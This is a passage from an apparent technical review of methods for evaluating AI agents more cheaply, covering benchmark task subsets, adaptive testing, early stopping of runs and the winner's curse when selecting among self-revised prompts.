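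The statistical model in tinyBenchmarks comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its simplest form, an agent with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *b* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%.

A result gives more information about an agent's ability if a small change in ability would change the chance of success, *p*, a lot, and if the result is not very noisy. Statisticians calculate this information by squaring the slope of *p* with respect to ability and dividing by the variance of the result. Both the slope and the variance equal *p*(1 − *p*), so the information from one task is also *p*(1 − *p*). It is largest, at 0.25, when the chance of success is 50%. At 30% or 70% it is still 0.21, but at 10% or 90% it is only 0.09.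 Fifty tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of solving therefore give as much information as about 139 tasks that it has a 10% chance of solving.

Nobody knows a new agent's chance of solving a task in advance, so developers estimate it from the share of earlier agents that solved the task. This works best if the new agent is about as good as the earlier ones. An agent two units stronger has an 88% chance of solving a task of average difficulty, and the result gives less than half as much information as it would for an agent at the earlier agents' level.

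### Keeping the tasks that 30–70% of agents solved

Ndzomga tested this idea in the most extensive replay of agent benchmarks, which covered seven benchmarks from HAL as well as Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Terminal-Bench had the richest data, with 101 agents, 23 scaffolds and five attempts at each task. The HAL benchmarks had 13 to 38 agents each.

The rule keeps every task that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, and ranks new agents by their average score on those tasks. Ndzomga chose this band before looking at the results and compared the rule with others that kept the same number of tasks. Five tests each set aside a different group of agents. In the table, the first number in each cell comes from the rule that did best on each benchmark, and the number in brackets is the average over all the rules.

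| Agents set aside | Spearman's *ρ* | Kendall's *τ* | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, using only others in its scaffold | 0.96 (0.86) | 0.87 (0.74) | 0.89 (0.65) |
| One, using all others | 0.95 (0.91) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.90 (0.74) |
| A random 20% | 0.90 (0.86) | 0.84 (0.79) | 0.54 (0.46) |
| All those in one scaffold | 0.92 (0.87) | 0.80 (0.73) | 0.65 (0.50) |
| Each new arrival, using earlier ones | 0.90 (0.85) | 0.81 (0.73) | 0.71 (0.52) |

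Rankings held up in every test, but score predictions became much worse in some. Ndzomga attributes the difference to changes in the population of agents, such as a new scaffold that shifts every score without changing the order. That is plausible for the scaffold test, but the lowest *R*² comes from the test that set aside a random 20% of agents, which come from the same population as the rest. On the HAL benchmarks, 20% is only about three to eight agents. If their scores are close together, even small prediction errors produce a low *R*², so part of the apparent decline may be due to the small groups.

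The first numbers are also somewhat optimistic, because nobody knows beforehand which rule will do best on a benchmark. The next table compares the 30–70% rule alone, averaged over the tests, with random subsets of the same size. Ndzomga drew 100 random subsets for each test, and the last column gives the worst and best results from any of them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks kept | *ρ*, 30–70% rule | *ρ*, random average | Random range |
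|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.962 to 0.991 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.872 to 0.987 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.695 to 0.977 |
| USACO | 307 | 93 | 0.938 | 0.924 | 0.700 to 0.995 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 28 | 0.944 | 0.860 | 0.708 to 0.957 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 0.901 | 0.780 | 0.588 to 0.910 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 0.921 | 0.808 | 0.543 to 0.962 |
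| SciCode | 65 | 4 | 0.736 | 0.364 | −0.189 to 0.734 |

Without SciCode, the rule removes 44–70% of the tasks and has an average *ρ* of about 0.94, compared with about 0.88 for random subsets. Nearly all of the difference comes from TAU-bench, CORE-Bench and Online Mind2Web. On the other four benchmarks, random subsets do almost as well on average.

Random subsets are less dependable, since a developer gets only one draw. On Online Mind2Web, the best of hundreds of random subsets ranked the agents almost as the full benchmark did, while the worst had a *ρ* of only 0.54. Most were much closer to the average.

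The rule failed on SciCode because only four of the 65 tasks were in the band. Ndzomga recommends widening the band to 25–75%, and then to 15–85%, when it contains less than 10% of a benchmark's tasks. A wider band preserves the ranking better but removes fewer tasks. In a later check on the other seven benchmarks, a 10–90% band had a *ρ* of about 0.98 but removed only about 30% of the tasks.

Leaving out the hardest tasks mattered most. A subset of only the hardest tasks had an average *ρ* of 0.64, because agents that all fail cannot be ranked. With SciCode included, the easiest tasks averaged 0.89, nearly as high as the 0.91 for the 30–70% rule. Most of the benchmarks were hard, so their easiest tasks were often ones that about half the agents solved.

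The rule also needs full results from some agents first. Five to ten fully tested agents give a usable first estimate of the pass rates, but Ndzomga found that stable rankings need closer to 15. If developers cannot take these results from a public leaderboard, they must run the full tests themselves, so the rule helps little when they have few agents to compare. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, where the rule removes 58% of the tasks, testing 15 of 20 agents in full would reduce total task runs by only about 15%. With 100 agents, the reduction would be about 49%.

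For SWE-bench Verified Mini, the replay compared the ranking on 21 tasks with the ranking on 50 tasks, not all 500. Using the 21 tasks to estimate the 500-task ranking adds sampling error from the choice of those 50 tasks, which this replay did not measure.

### Chosen subsets against random ones

Two later projects chose subsets in different ways and compared them with stronger random baselines. *cua-speedrun* looks for a subset that resembles the whole benchmark, rather than keeping tasks of medium difficulty. It describes each task by the scores earlier agents got on it, then swaps tasks in and out until the subset's mix of score patterns is as close as possible to that of the full set.

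For OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, this method chose 50 of 295 tasks, and those 50 took 15.1% of the total running time. In tests that held out each of nine agents in turn, *ρ* was 0.98 and the average error was 2.16 points, compared with 4.02 points for random subsets balanced by difficulty.

The advantage is less certain than it appears from these numbers. The error was 4.36 points with 49 chosen tasks and 4.21 with 51, both higher than the random average at 50. Adding or removing one task cannot change a method's real quality that much, so the result at 50 was probably lucky. With 32 tasks, the chosen subset's error averaged 4.4 points, compared with 5.1 for random subsets balanced by difficulty and 5.9 for purely random ones.

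Benchmarks also differ in how far they can be cut. The project required a *ρ* of at least 0.95 at the chosen subset size and at the sizes one task larger and one task smaller. CUA-World, a benchmark of long computer tasks, met this standard with 26 of its 143 tasks, but OSWorld 2.0 needed 52 of its 63.

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) found even less benefit from choosing tasks. Their benchmark has 240 tasks in eight areas of teamwork, such as negotiating or reporting misconduct. For a smaller "Lite" version, they picked five tasks per area by repeatedly adding the task that best reproduced the full score. These 40 tasks need 17% as many runs as the full evaluation.

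| How the 40 tasks were tested | Kendall's *τ* | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen and tested on the same 25 model configurations | 0.94 | 2.5 points |
| Chosen on half of them, tested on the other half | 0.89 | 3.3 points |
| Random tasks, five per area | 0.88 | 3.5 points |

Most of the apparent advantage came from testing the subset on the models used to choose it. Wu and colleagues conclude that any balanced subset of this size keeps most of the ranking. Their random subsets probably did so well because each one covers all eight areas equally.

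*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), a larger study of ordinary models, found a similar result. It compared 11 methods of predicting a model's full benchmark score from a subset of questions, using 19 benchmarks with results from at least 84 models on each. Every method could use 50 questions per new model. When the new models were a random sample of all the models, the best method from tinyBenchmarks reduced the average error by 30% compared with the plain score on random questions. A simpler method, which drew questions at random and predicted the full score with a regression on earlier models, reduced it by 37%. The gain came mostly from using earlier results to interpret the answers, and the choice of questions mattered little.

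### When agents outgrow a subset

Developers usually want to test agents that are better than the existing ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt simulated this by choosing questions and fitting predictions with weaker models, then testing the methods on the strongest. None of the earlier methods consistently beat the plain average over random questions. Prediction errors grew as a new model's answers differed more from those of earlier models.

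One method did keep a modest advantage. It starts with the score on a random sample and corrects it for how easy the sample seems to be. Suppose an agent solves 60% of 50 random tasks from a benchmark of 500, and a regression on earlier agents predicts 58% for those tasks and 50% for the other 450. The sample seems eight points easier than the rest. The method subtracts 90% of this difference, because 90% of the tasks are untested, and estimates a full score of 60 − 0.9 × 8 = 52.8%. If the regression is poor, the correction adds some noise but little bias, because the tasks are a random sample.

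Under item response theory, the hard tasks that the 30–70% rule removes may be the best ones for ranking future agents, even if they are useless for ranking today's. If a new generation is two units stronger on the theory's ability scale, it has a 76–95% chance of solving tasks that 30–70% of the old agents solved. The most informative tasks for the new agents are those that only 12% of the old agents solved, which the rule has removed.

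This may already be happening to the OSWorld subset. GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort fully solved 42 of the 50 tasks in all five runs and solved two others in four of the five. A better agent can therefore outscore it on only about eight tasks. *cua-speedrun* warns that its subsets may need to be checked again as agents' abilities change.

Ndzomga's test with new arrivals looks more reassuring. On Terminal-Bench, 51 of the 101 agents joined in the 3.5 months after launch, many of them in new scaffolds, and the 30–70% rule ranked new arrivals with a *ρ* of 0.975. But Ndzomga chose the tasks again before each arrival, using all the agents so far, so the test does not show how well a subset fixed at launch would have ranked later agents.

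Ndzomga suggests occasionally doing full runs to check a subset in regular use, and choosing new tasks if *ρ* falls below 0.75. That limit is low for anyone who needs to compare individual agents. If scores are normally distributed, a *ρ* of 0.75 means that the subset puts more than one in five pairs of agents in the wrong order.

### Choosing the next task after each result

Adaptive testing avoids some of this problem by choosing tasks for each agent. Fluid Benchmarking (2025), one of the methods in the survey by Ling and colleagues, uses item response theory. It updates its estimate of a model's ability after every answer, then selects the question that gives the most information at that ability.

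Suppose the evaluator first assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent first gets a task of difficulty 0. If it succeeds, the most plausible ability rises to 0.40, so the next task has that difficulty. A second success raises the estimate to 0.74. If the agent then fails a task of difficulty 0.74, the estimate drops to 0.45.

How much adaptive choice can reduce the number of tasks depends on the agent. For an agent of average ability, tasks in the 30–70% band already provide about 95% as much information as perfectly matched ones, so adaptive choice gains almost nothing. An agent two units stronger would need fewer than half as many matched tasks as tasks from that band, as long as the benchmark contains enough hard ones. A benchmark of 50 or 100 tasks may run out of hard tasks quickly.

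The estimates of difficulty must also be good. In *cua-speedrun*'s comparison with 32 tasks, a method inspired by item response theory had an average error of 8.1 points, worse than choosing tasks at random. It had only eight agents to learn the difficulties from. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) addresses this shortage for coding agents by estimating ability and difficulty from features of the agents and tasks. Its model can make predictions for a task no agent has attempted, which could reduce the number of full runs needed at the start.

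Ling and colleagues point out two practical drawbacks. Each task can be chosen only after the previous result is in, which is a serious problem when one task takes an hour. Different agents also attempt different tasks, so the developer can no longer make simple paired comparisons or treat the average score on those tasks as an estimate of the full score. A developer who wants a percentage has to calculate it from the agent's estimated ability.

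### Ending a run once its result is predictable

EarlyEval, a system from Shi and colleagues, keeps every task but stops some attempts early. After each step, two classifiers built from decision trees estimate the probabilities that the attempt will succeed and that it will fail. If either estimate passes a preset threshold, EarlyEval ends the attempt and records the predicted result.

The classifiers learn from more than 21,000 attempts by other agents. They use signs such as repeated actions, error messages and the time since the last edit. On SWE-bench Verified they can also compare the agent's work with the human solution, but removing that information reduced the share of steps saved only from 26.0% to 24.7%.

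Shi and colleagues set aside one agent at a time and trained the classifiers on the rest. For Terminal-Bench, they also removed from the training data every agent that used the same model as the set-aside agent, or every agent that used the same scaffold. Toolathlon tests the use of software tools.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average change in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
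| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26.0% | 32.7% | 1.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, unfamiliar model | 0.90 | 25.4% | 42.7% | 2.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, unfamiliar scaffold | 0.85 | 17.7% | 29.2% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon | 0.90 | 23.0% | 44.1% | 0.9 points |

Input tokens fall by more than steps because the last steps of an attempt have the longest history as input. The rankings stayed close to the full rankings, with a *ρ* between 0.959 and 0.994. A lower threshold saves more steps but distorts the scores. With a threshold of 0.75 on SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval saves 63.4% of steps and changes scores by 4.1 points on average.

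Prediction is harder with an unfamiliar scaffold than with an unfamiliar model. At the same threshold of 0.90 on Terminal-Bench, the saving is 25.4% for unfamiliar models and 7.0% for unfamiliar scaffolds. The classifiers rely on patterns in an attempt that the scaffold determines, for example how often the agent edits or runs tests. Developers who keep changing the scaffold would probably save less than the headline figures.

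Some agents also had larger errors than the average. For the Terminal-Bench and Toolathlon rankings, Shi and colleagues used only the failure classifier, because success was hard to predict there. Its mistakes can only turn a success into a failure. With unfamiliar models, OpenHands running Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.6 points, while Claude Code with the same model lost 1.2. A gap that large could hide a real improvement of three points.

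A developer could combine early stopping with a subset. Removing 58% of the tasks and 26% of the remaining steps would leave about 31% of the original steps. The actual saving may be smaller, since attempts at tasks of medium difficulty are probably harder to predict.

### What a high rank correlation can hide

Like the reliability of a ranking, a rank correlation depends on how much the agents differ as well as on how accurate the subset is. Suppose the subset adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points to each agent's score, and the full scores have a standard deviation of *s* points. The ordinary correlation between the two is then

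*r* = *s* / √(*s*² + 5²)

If the full scores are widely spread, with an *s* of 20 points, the correlation is 0.97. It falls to 0.71 if *s* is 5 and to 0.37 if *s* is 2, although the subset is equally accurate in all three cases. Scores in the teamwork benchmark are widely spread, from about 19 to 82. A *ρ* of 0.94 from such a leaderboard is weak evidence of how well the same subset would rank versions of a single agent.

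The mistakes also fall mostly on close pairs. With the same 5-point error, a subset reverses two agents that are 20 points apart about 0.25% of the time, agents 5 points apart 24% of the time, and agents 2 points apart 39% of the time. In a ranking of 20 agents, a *τ* of 0.80 leaves 19 of the 190 pairs in the wrong order, and those are likely to be the pairs a buyer or developer finds hardest to choose between.

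Another source of inflation is that the subset's tasks count towards the full score. If all agents were equally good and every result were an independent coin toss, scores on *k* of *N* tasks would still correlate with full scores at √(*k*/*N*). For 21 of 50 tasks that is 0.65, entirely because the same chance results count in both scores. Comparing subset scores with scores on the remaining tasks, or with scores from a second run, avoids this.

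The teamwork benchmark has 160 public tasks and another 80 that Wu and colleagues kept private. The rankings on the two sets agreed with a *τ* of 0.87. Because the sets don't overlap, a lucky result on one task could not count in both rankings. Rankings of very different models can therefore carry over to new tasks.

Rank correlation also requires the subset to order every pair of agents, even when the evidence is weak. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) replayed comparisons between pairs of agents and allowed a third answer, "undecided". The decision rule repeatedly resampled the tasks seen so far and declared a result only if at least 95% of the resamples agreed. It also required each group of tasks, such as those from one code repository, to appear roughly in proportion to its share of the benchmark.

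Huang counted a subset as large enough if it gave the wrong answer in at most 5% of cases and left at most 25% of comparisons undecided. The table shows the share of tasks needed to meet both limits, by the size of the lead the evaluator wanted to detect.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Any lead | More than 5 points | More than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (operating apps through code) | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
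| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | Over 95% | 55% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 496 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

On SWE-bench Lite, far fewer tasks were needed to predict which agent would lead on the full benchmark when only larger leads counted. When any lead counted, the full result could depend on a single task, which no subset can predict reliably. Even the full benchmark cannot reliably show which agent is better when the lead is that small, because repeating the runs could reverse it.

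The 90% for SWE-bench Verified probably reflects Huang's coverage rule more than sampling error. Of the 78 pairs of agents, 54 differed by more than 10 points, a lead that 124 tasks, a quarter of the benchmark, would often be enough to detect. Yet with that many tasks, the rule left 94% of comparisons undecided. The rule also affected the result on SWE-bench Lite, where 75% of the tasks became enough to detect any lead once each repository was allowed one task fewer than its share.

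Running the cheapest tasks first was a poor way to save money. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but it never covered the three service areas in the right proportions. An evaluator deciding from those tasks alone missed four of the five leads larger than 5 points. This was a small test, with only four agents.

### Stable rankings of systems, unstable rankings of models

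A subset can closely reproduce a benchmark's full ranking even when that ranking is unreliable, so the replays don't contradict the finding by Hardy and colleagues that many benchmarks rank models unreliably. On Online Mind2Web, the ranking from Ndzomga's subset had a *ρ* of 0.92 with the full ranking, while Hardy and colleagues put the reliability of the model ranking at only 0.15.

Each row in Ndzomga's table is a complete system, a model together with its scaffold, and its subset and full-benchmark scores come from the same attempts. If the scaffold happens to suit the model, both scores are high and the ranks agree. Devstral-2, for instance, scored much higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym. A good subset would reproduce the score in each scaffold, and both results would count as successes in a replay, even though they give opposite impressions of the model.

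Setting aside a whole scaffold does not remove this difficulty, because that test measures whether tasks chosen with other scaffolds can still rank the systems in the new one, not whether the best model in one scaffold is also the best in another. Ndzomga suggests that scaffolds rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one, but acknowledges that the data cannot confirm this explanation.

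## Controlled experiments: picking the best of many candidates on few tasks

Replays measure how well a subset ranks a fixed group of agents. A developer who uses a subset to pick the best of many new versions also faces the winner's curse, in which the highest score is usually partly luck and so tends to overstate the winner's ability. Selecting agents with a single gate inflates their scores in a similar way, but the winner's curse grows with the number of candidates.

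### Sixteen equally good agents

Suppose 16 agents each solve exactly half of all tasks, and each is tested on its own random sample of 50. Each score then has a standard error of about 7 points. The highest of 16 independent scores is on average 1.77 standard errors, or about 12 points, above the true rate of 50%, so the top scorer gets about 62%. On 50 new tasks, that agent would average 50%.

The table shows how many points too high the best score is on average when every agent has a true solve rate of 50%.

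| Tasks per agent | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 16 | 27 | 37 |
| 50 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| 200 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

### A formula for the overstatement

Real candidates differ in quality, and they usually attempt the same tasks. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that allows for both. They consider a program that proposes *K* changes to its current version, tests them on a selection set, and looks at the one with the highest score. The overstatement is that candidate's measured gain over the current version minus its true gain. If gains and errors follow normal distributions, its average is

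overstatement = (1 − *h*²) *σ* *κ<sub>K</sub>* + E[*c*]

- *κ<sub>K</sub>* is the average of the largest of *K* standard normal random numbers. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16.
- *σ* is the spread of the candidates' measured gains. Its square is *s*² + *e*², where *s* is the standard deviation of their true gains and *e* that of each candidate's own measurement error.
- *h*² is *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²), the share of this variance that comes from real differences.
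- *c* is the error that all the candidates share, and E[*c*] is its average.

In the example of 16 equal agents, *s* is 0 and *e* is 7, so the formula gives 7 × 1.77, or 12.4 points. If the agents' true solve rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, the overstatement would fall to about 7 points, because the winner would more often be a better agent rather than just a lucky one.

The shared error arises because every candidate is compared with the same current version on the same tasks. If the current version scored too low on them by chance, all the measured gains are too large by the same amount. The shared error cannot change which candidate wins, and it averages zero on a fresh selection set. Sharing tasks therefore reduces the winner's curse. In Hu and Tang's runs, a candidate's own error made up only 44–60% of the error variance. If the error has a standard deviation of 7 points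 and half its variance is shared, the best of 16 equally good candidates looks 8.7 points too good on average, compared with 12.4 if none is shared.

*Winning by Peeking* (2026) found that the effect can be small in software that searches for machine-learning models. Across 58 datasets, choosing the model with the best test score instead of the best score on separate validation data raised the reported accuracy by 0.11 points with two candidates and 0.27 with 80. All the models attempted the same test examples, so most of their error cancelled.

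The formula describes the best-scoring candidate before the program decides whether to keep it. Keeping only apparent improvements adds more bias if most changes are harmful. If a single change makes an agent 7 points worse and the measurement's standard error is also 7 points, the change looks like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain averages 3.7 points, which overstates the true effect by 10.7 points.

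### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In Hu and Tang's main experiments, small Qwen language models revised their own instructions. Each search began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In every generation, the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The program scored these on the selection set and kept the best if it scored higher than the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance. Hu and Tang then measured true accuracy on 600 held-out items.

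The experiments used three kinds of task. In TREC, the model sorts questions by the type of answer they need. In Banking77, it sorts bank customers' messages by topic. In GSM8K, it solves school arithmetic problems.

Exploratory runs also scored every candidate on the held-out items. The first rewrite often helped. On TREC, for example, 75–100% of first-generation candidates beat the starting sentence. In later generations, only 4–39% of candidates beat the instruction they came from, and the average rewrite lowered the score in every setting. With 16 selection items, the best candidate's real lead over its group's average was 1–51% of its measured lead.

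Hu and Tang then fixed their design and hypotheses in writing before running a new study, with eight searches for each selection set size. In this table, the gap is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy, and the gain is the improvement in held-out accuracy over the starting sentence. Both are in points.

| Model and task | Gap, 16 items | Gap, 64 | Gap, 256 | Gain, 16 items | Gain, 64 | Gain, 256 |
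|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

With 16 items, the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. This reduction in the gap was statistically significant in three settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. In the 16-item searches on Banking77, the selection score rose by an average of 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

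A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one, but it took 16 times as many evaluations. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points and could easily be due to chance.

A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve, so Hu and Tang also ran searches that started from a competent instruction, using a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. With 16 items, the average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. The comparison is exploratory because Hu and Tang added half of these searches after seeing the first results, but it is the closest of their experiments to the situation of a developer whose agent already works well.

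### How reuse changes later decisions

These searches used the same selection items in every generation, as most systems do. An instruction that wins partly by luck therefore keeps its inflated score, and every later candidate has to beat that score.

For example, suppose the current version has a true accuracy of 60% but answered 12 of 16 items correctly, or 75%. To win, a candidate with a true accuracy of 65% must get at least 13 right. If its results are independent of the current version's, this happens about 13% of the time. If both versions attempted 16 fresh items, the candidate would win about 54% of the time. The inflated score also protects the search from bad changes. A candidate with a true accuracy of 55% would win about 3% of the time, compared with 32% if both versions attempted fresh items.

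Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It would make greedy acceptance stricter than it looks, but it would also keep a version whose score was partly due to luck. The strictness depends on whether rewrites share the luck of the version they came from, which is likely if they get the same items right.

The commits (changes that the search keeps) in the pre-registered study fit this account. With 16 items, first-generation commits overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 that the model predicted from earlier pilot runs. Predictions for individual settings were less accurate, with errors of as much as 6 points. Commits against an instruction that had already won on the same items overstated their gains by only 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 that the formula gives for a fresh set. The errors still accumulated over the search. After adjusting for how easy each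 set was for the starting instruction, scores were 7.6 points too high in the first three generations and 13.6 points too high after the tenth.

Drawing new items every generation removes this accumulated luck, but also the protection. In the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, TREC with 64 items, three searches made 33 commits instead of 16, and the held-out gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. Three searches are too few to be conclusive, especially since the searches with fresh items also produced fewer valid candidates, but they suggest that a developer should not expect fresh items alone to produce a better agent.

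### More candidates or more validation items

With a fixed evaluation budget, a smaller selection set makes it possible to test more candidates. Hu and Tang measured this trade-off in the prompt optimiser GEPA and compared it with MIPROv2, which proposes a fixed list of instructions and searches it. Each row averages five searches, and the GEPA results are for a budget of 2,250 evaluations.

| Optimiser and task | Validation items | Candidates | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
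|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 91 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 64 | 32 | 26.6 | 20.4 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 9 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 91 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 64 | 32 | 11.2 | 1.3 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 16 proposed | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 16 proposed | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 16 proposed | 5.0 | −1.6 |
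| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 16 proposed | 2.5 | 0.1 |

Larger validation sets did not detectably increase GEPA's held-out gain. With 16 items, GEPA chose less accurately but had about ten times as many prompts to choose from. The reported gain was badly inflated. On TREC it was 45.0 points, while the real gain was 18.5. A developer who only wants a better prompt could reasonably use the small set, as long as nobody else relies on the validation score to make a decision.

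Both versions of the MIPROv2 experiment used almost exactly the same proposed instructions and the same number of trials, so more search did not compensate for the smaller set. The larger set doubled the held-out gain on TREC and did better in all five searches, but it needed 16 times as many evaluations. The TREC searches in which models rewrote their own instructions had a similar design. The results for GEPA and MIPROv2 are therefore compatible. More items help when the number of candidates stays the same, but at a fixed budget they also reduce the amount of search, which may cancel out the gain from better choices.

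The GEPA comparison used equal numbers of evaluations but not equal total compute. GEPA called a larger model to write revisions an average of 107 times with 16 items, and 10 times or fewer with 256. With five searches per row, the results also can't rule out a real difference of several points in either direction.

GEPA's reported gains were least reliable when it had little left to improve. Starting from its own best prompts, with 16 validation items, it reported gains of 25.0 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. The formula predicted too little inflation in such cases. Large overstatements were 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted value, probably because the search had already used the validation set to decide which prompts to develop.

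### Stricter acceptance rules

If greedy acceptance keeps lucky candidates, demanding stronger evidence seems the obvious remedy. Hu and Tang derive a threshold for a single decision. If the average change has a true effect of *μ*, and measurement errors are independent, the program should keep the best candidate only if its measured gain exceeds

*τ* = −*μe*²/*s*²

Suppose the average change lowers accuracy by 5 points, true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the measurement error is 7 points. The threshold is then 5 × 49/25 = 9.8 points. Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which is right only if changes have no effect on average.

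The experiments tested a rule of this kind that adjusted for shared errors and used settings from pilot runs. They also tested McNemar's test at the 5% level and a select-then-confirm rule, which chooses a candidate on half of the items and keeps it only if it also wins on the other half.

On isolated decisions with 16 fresh items, a more cautious rule helped a little. Greedy decisions lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points on average, while the pilot-based rule raised it by 0.28. Over whole searches with 16 reused items, the pilot-based rule finished 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance, and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 behind. Neither difference was significant across the four settings together, but neither rule showed the hoped-for improvement. McNemar's test did much worse on TREC, where it lost 7.4 points of gain for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one. It accepted only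 three changes in 16 searches, so it rejected most of the large early improvements as well as the noise.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about strict acceptance. It compares each change with the current version on the same items and uses an anytime-valid betting test to decide whether to keep the change. The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, 40 selection items and a separate audit set of 120.

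In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so the search had a single large improvement to find. Of the changes that greedy acceptance kept, 30% to 42% brought no improvement on the audit set. PACE kept only the real improvement. On the 1.5B model, both rules gained 57 points. On the 3B model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance gained 54, but the greedy results varied so much across the five searches that chance could explain the difference.

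In another experiment, the models answered with some randomness and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per search, of which 72–100% did not help, and the weakest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. PACE kept fewer than one change per search on average, and accuracy barely changed.

The size of the available gains partly explains the conflict with Hu and Tang. PACE bets half its wealth each time, so it accepts a candidate only after at least eight more wins than losses. A candidate that is 57 points better reaches that margin easily, but candidates rarely reach it on a set of 16 items. When ZayxShawn made the planted improvement smaller, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14, the same pattern as in Hu and Tang's whole searches.

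Reusing stored answers may explain another part. Hu and Tang's program stored each instruction's answers, so an instruction that won by luck kept its high score and blocked later changes. If a model with random outputs answers the items again in each comparison, the winner doesn't keep its lucky score, and greedy acceptance loses that protection against later changes. A developer who reruns the parent agent for each comparison might therefore benefit more from a strict rule than Hu and Tang's results suggest.

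PACE's 5% error limit also applies to each decision separately, so a search that tests 100 useless changes could accept about five. The limit no longer holds if the developer first picks the best of several candidates on the same items.

A search must also choose which candidate to develop further, and the current score can be a poor guide. *Beneath the Surface* found that selecting by current score identified the candidate with the most room to improve more than 55% of the time on coding tasks. On general tasks, it did worse than random choice, which would have been right 25% of the time.

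### Estimating the winner's real score

A developer can accept greedy selection and correct the reported score afterwards. The simplest way is to test the starting and final versions on items that weren't used in the search. Hu and Tang examined this for 151 searches with 16 selection items. The gains reported from those searches were overstated by 10.8 points on average. An audit with 64 unused items removed the average bias and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The audit took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number used in the search. But the average real gain was only 6.2 points, so one audit of this size often could not show whether a particular search had produced any real gain.

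*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a method that starts after the search is over, when the developer has a fixed shortlist. SIREN randomly splits a new pool of items in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to give every candidate a weight and the other half to score the weighted mixture. The reported score is the average of the ten results, with a margin of error that accounts for the choice of both weights and items.

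Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with 11 models and two ways of searching for prompts. The best candidate's score on the whole pool was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of it.

These figures exaggerate the winner's curse because they use the expected score of SIREN's mixture of candidates as the reference. With the experiment's settings, a candidate scoring 40% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one scoring 30%, so the mixture is close to a plain average of the shortlist. Most developers would deploy the best candidate instead. Another method in the same experiment picks a single winner on one half of the items and scores it on the other half. Its results were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the best score on the whole pool. This gap is a better estimate of the winner's curse in this experiment,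 and it is much smaller than the one in Hu and Tang's searches with 16 items.

SIREN corrects what a developer reports after a search, but it cannot recover a good candidate that the search rejected. PACE changes which candidates survive the search and gives little information about how good the final one is.

### Evidence from agents

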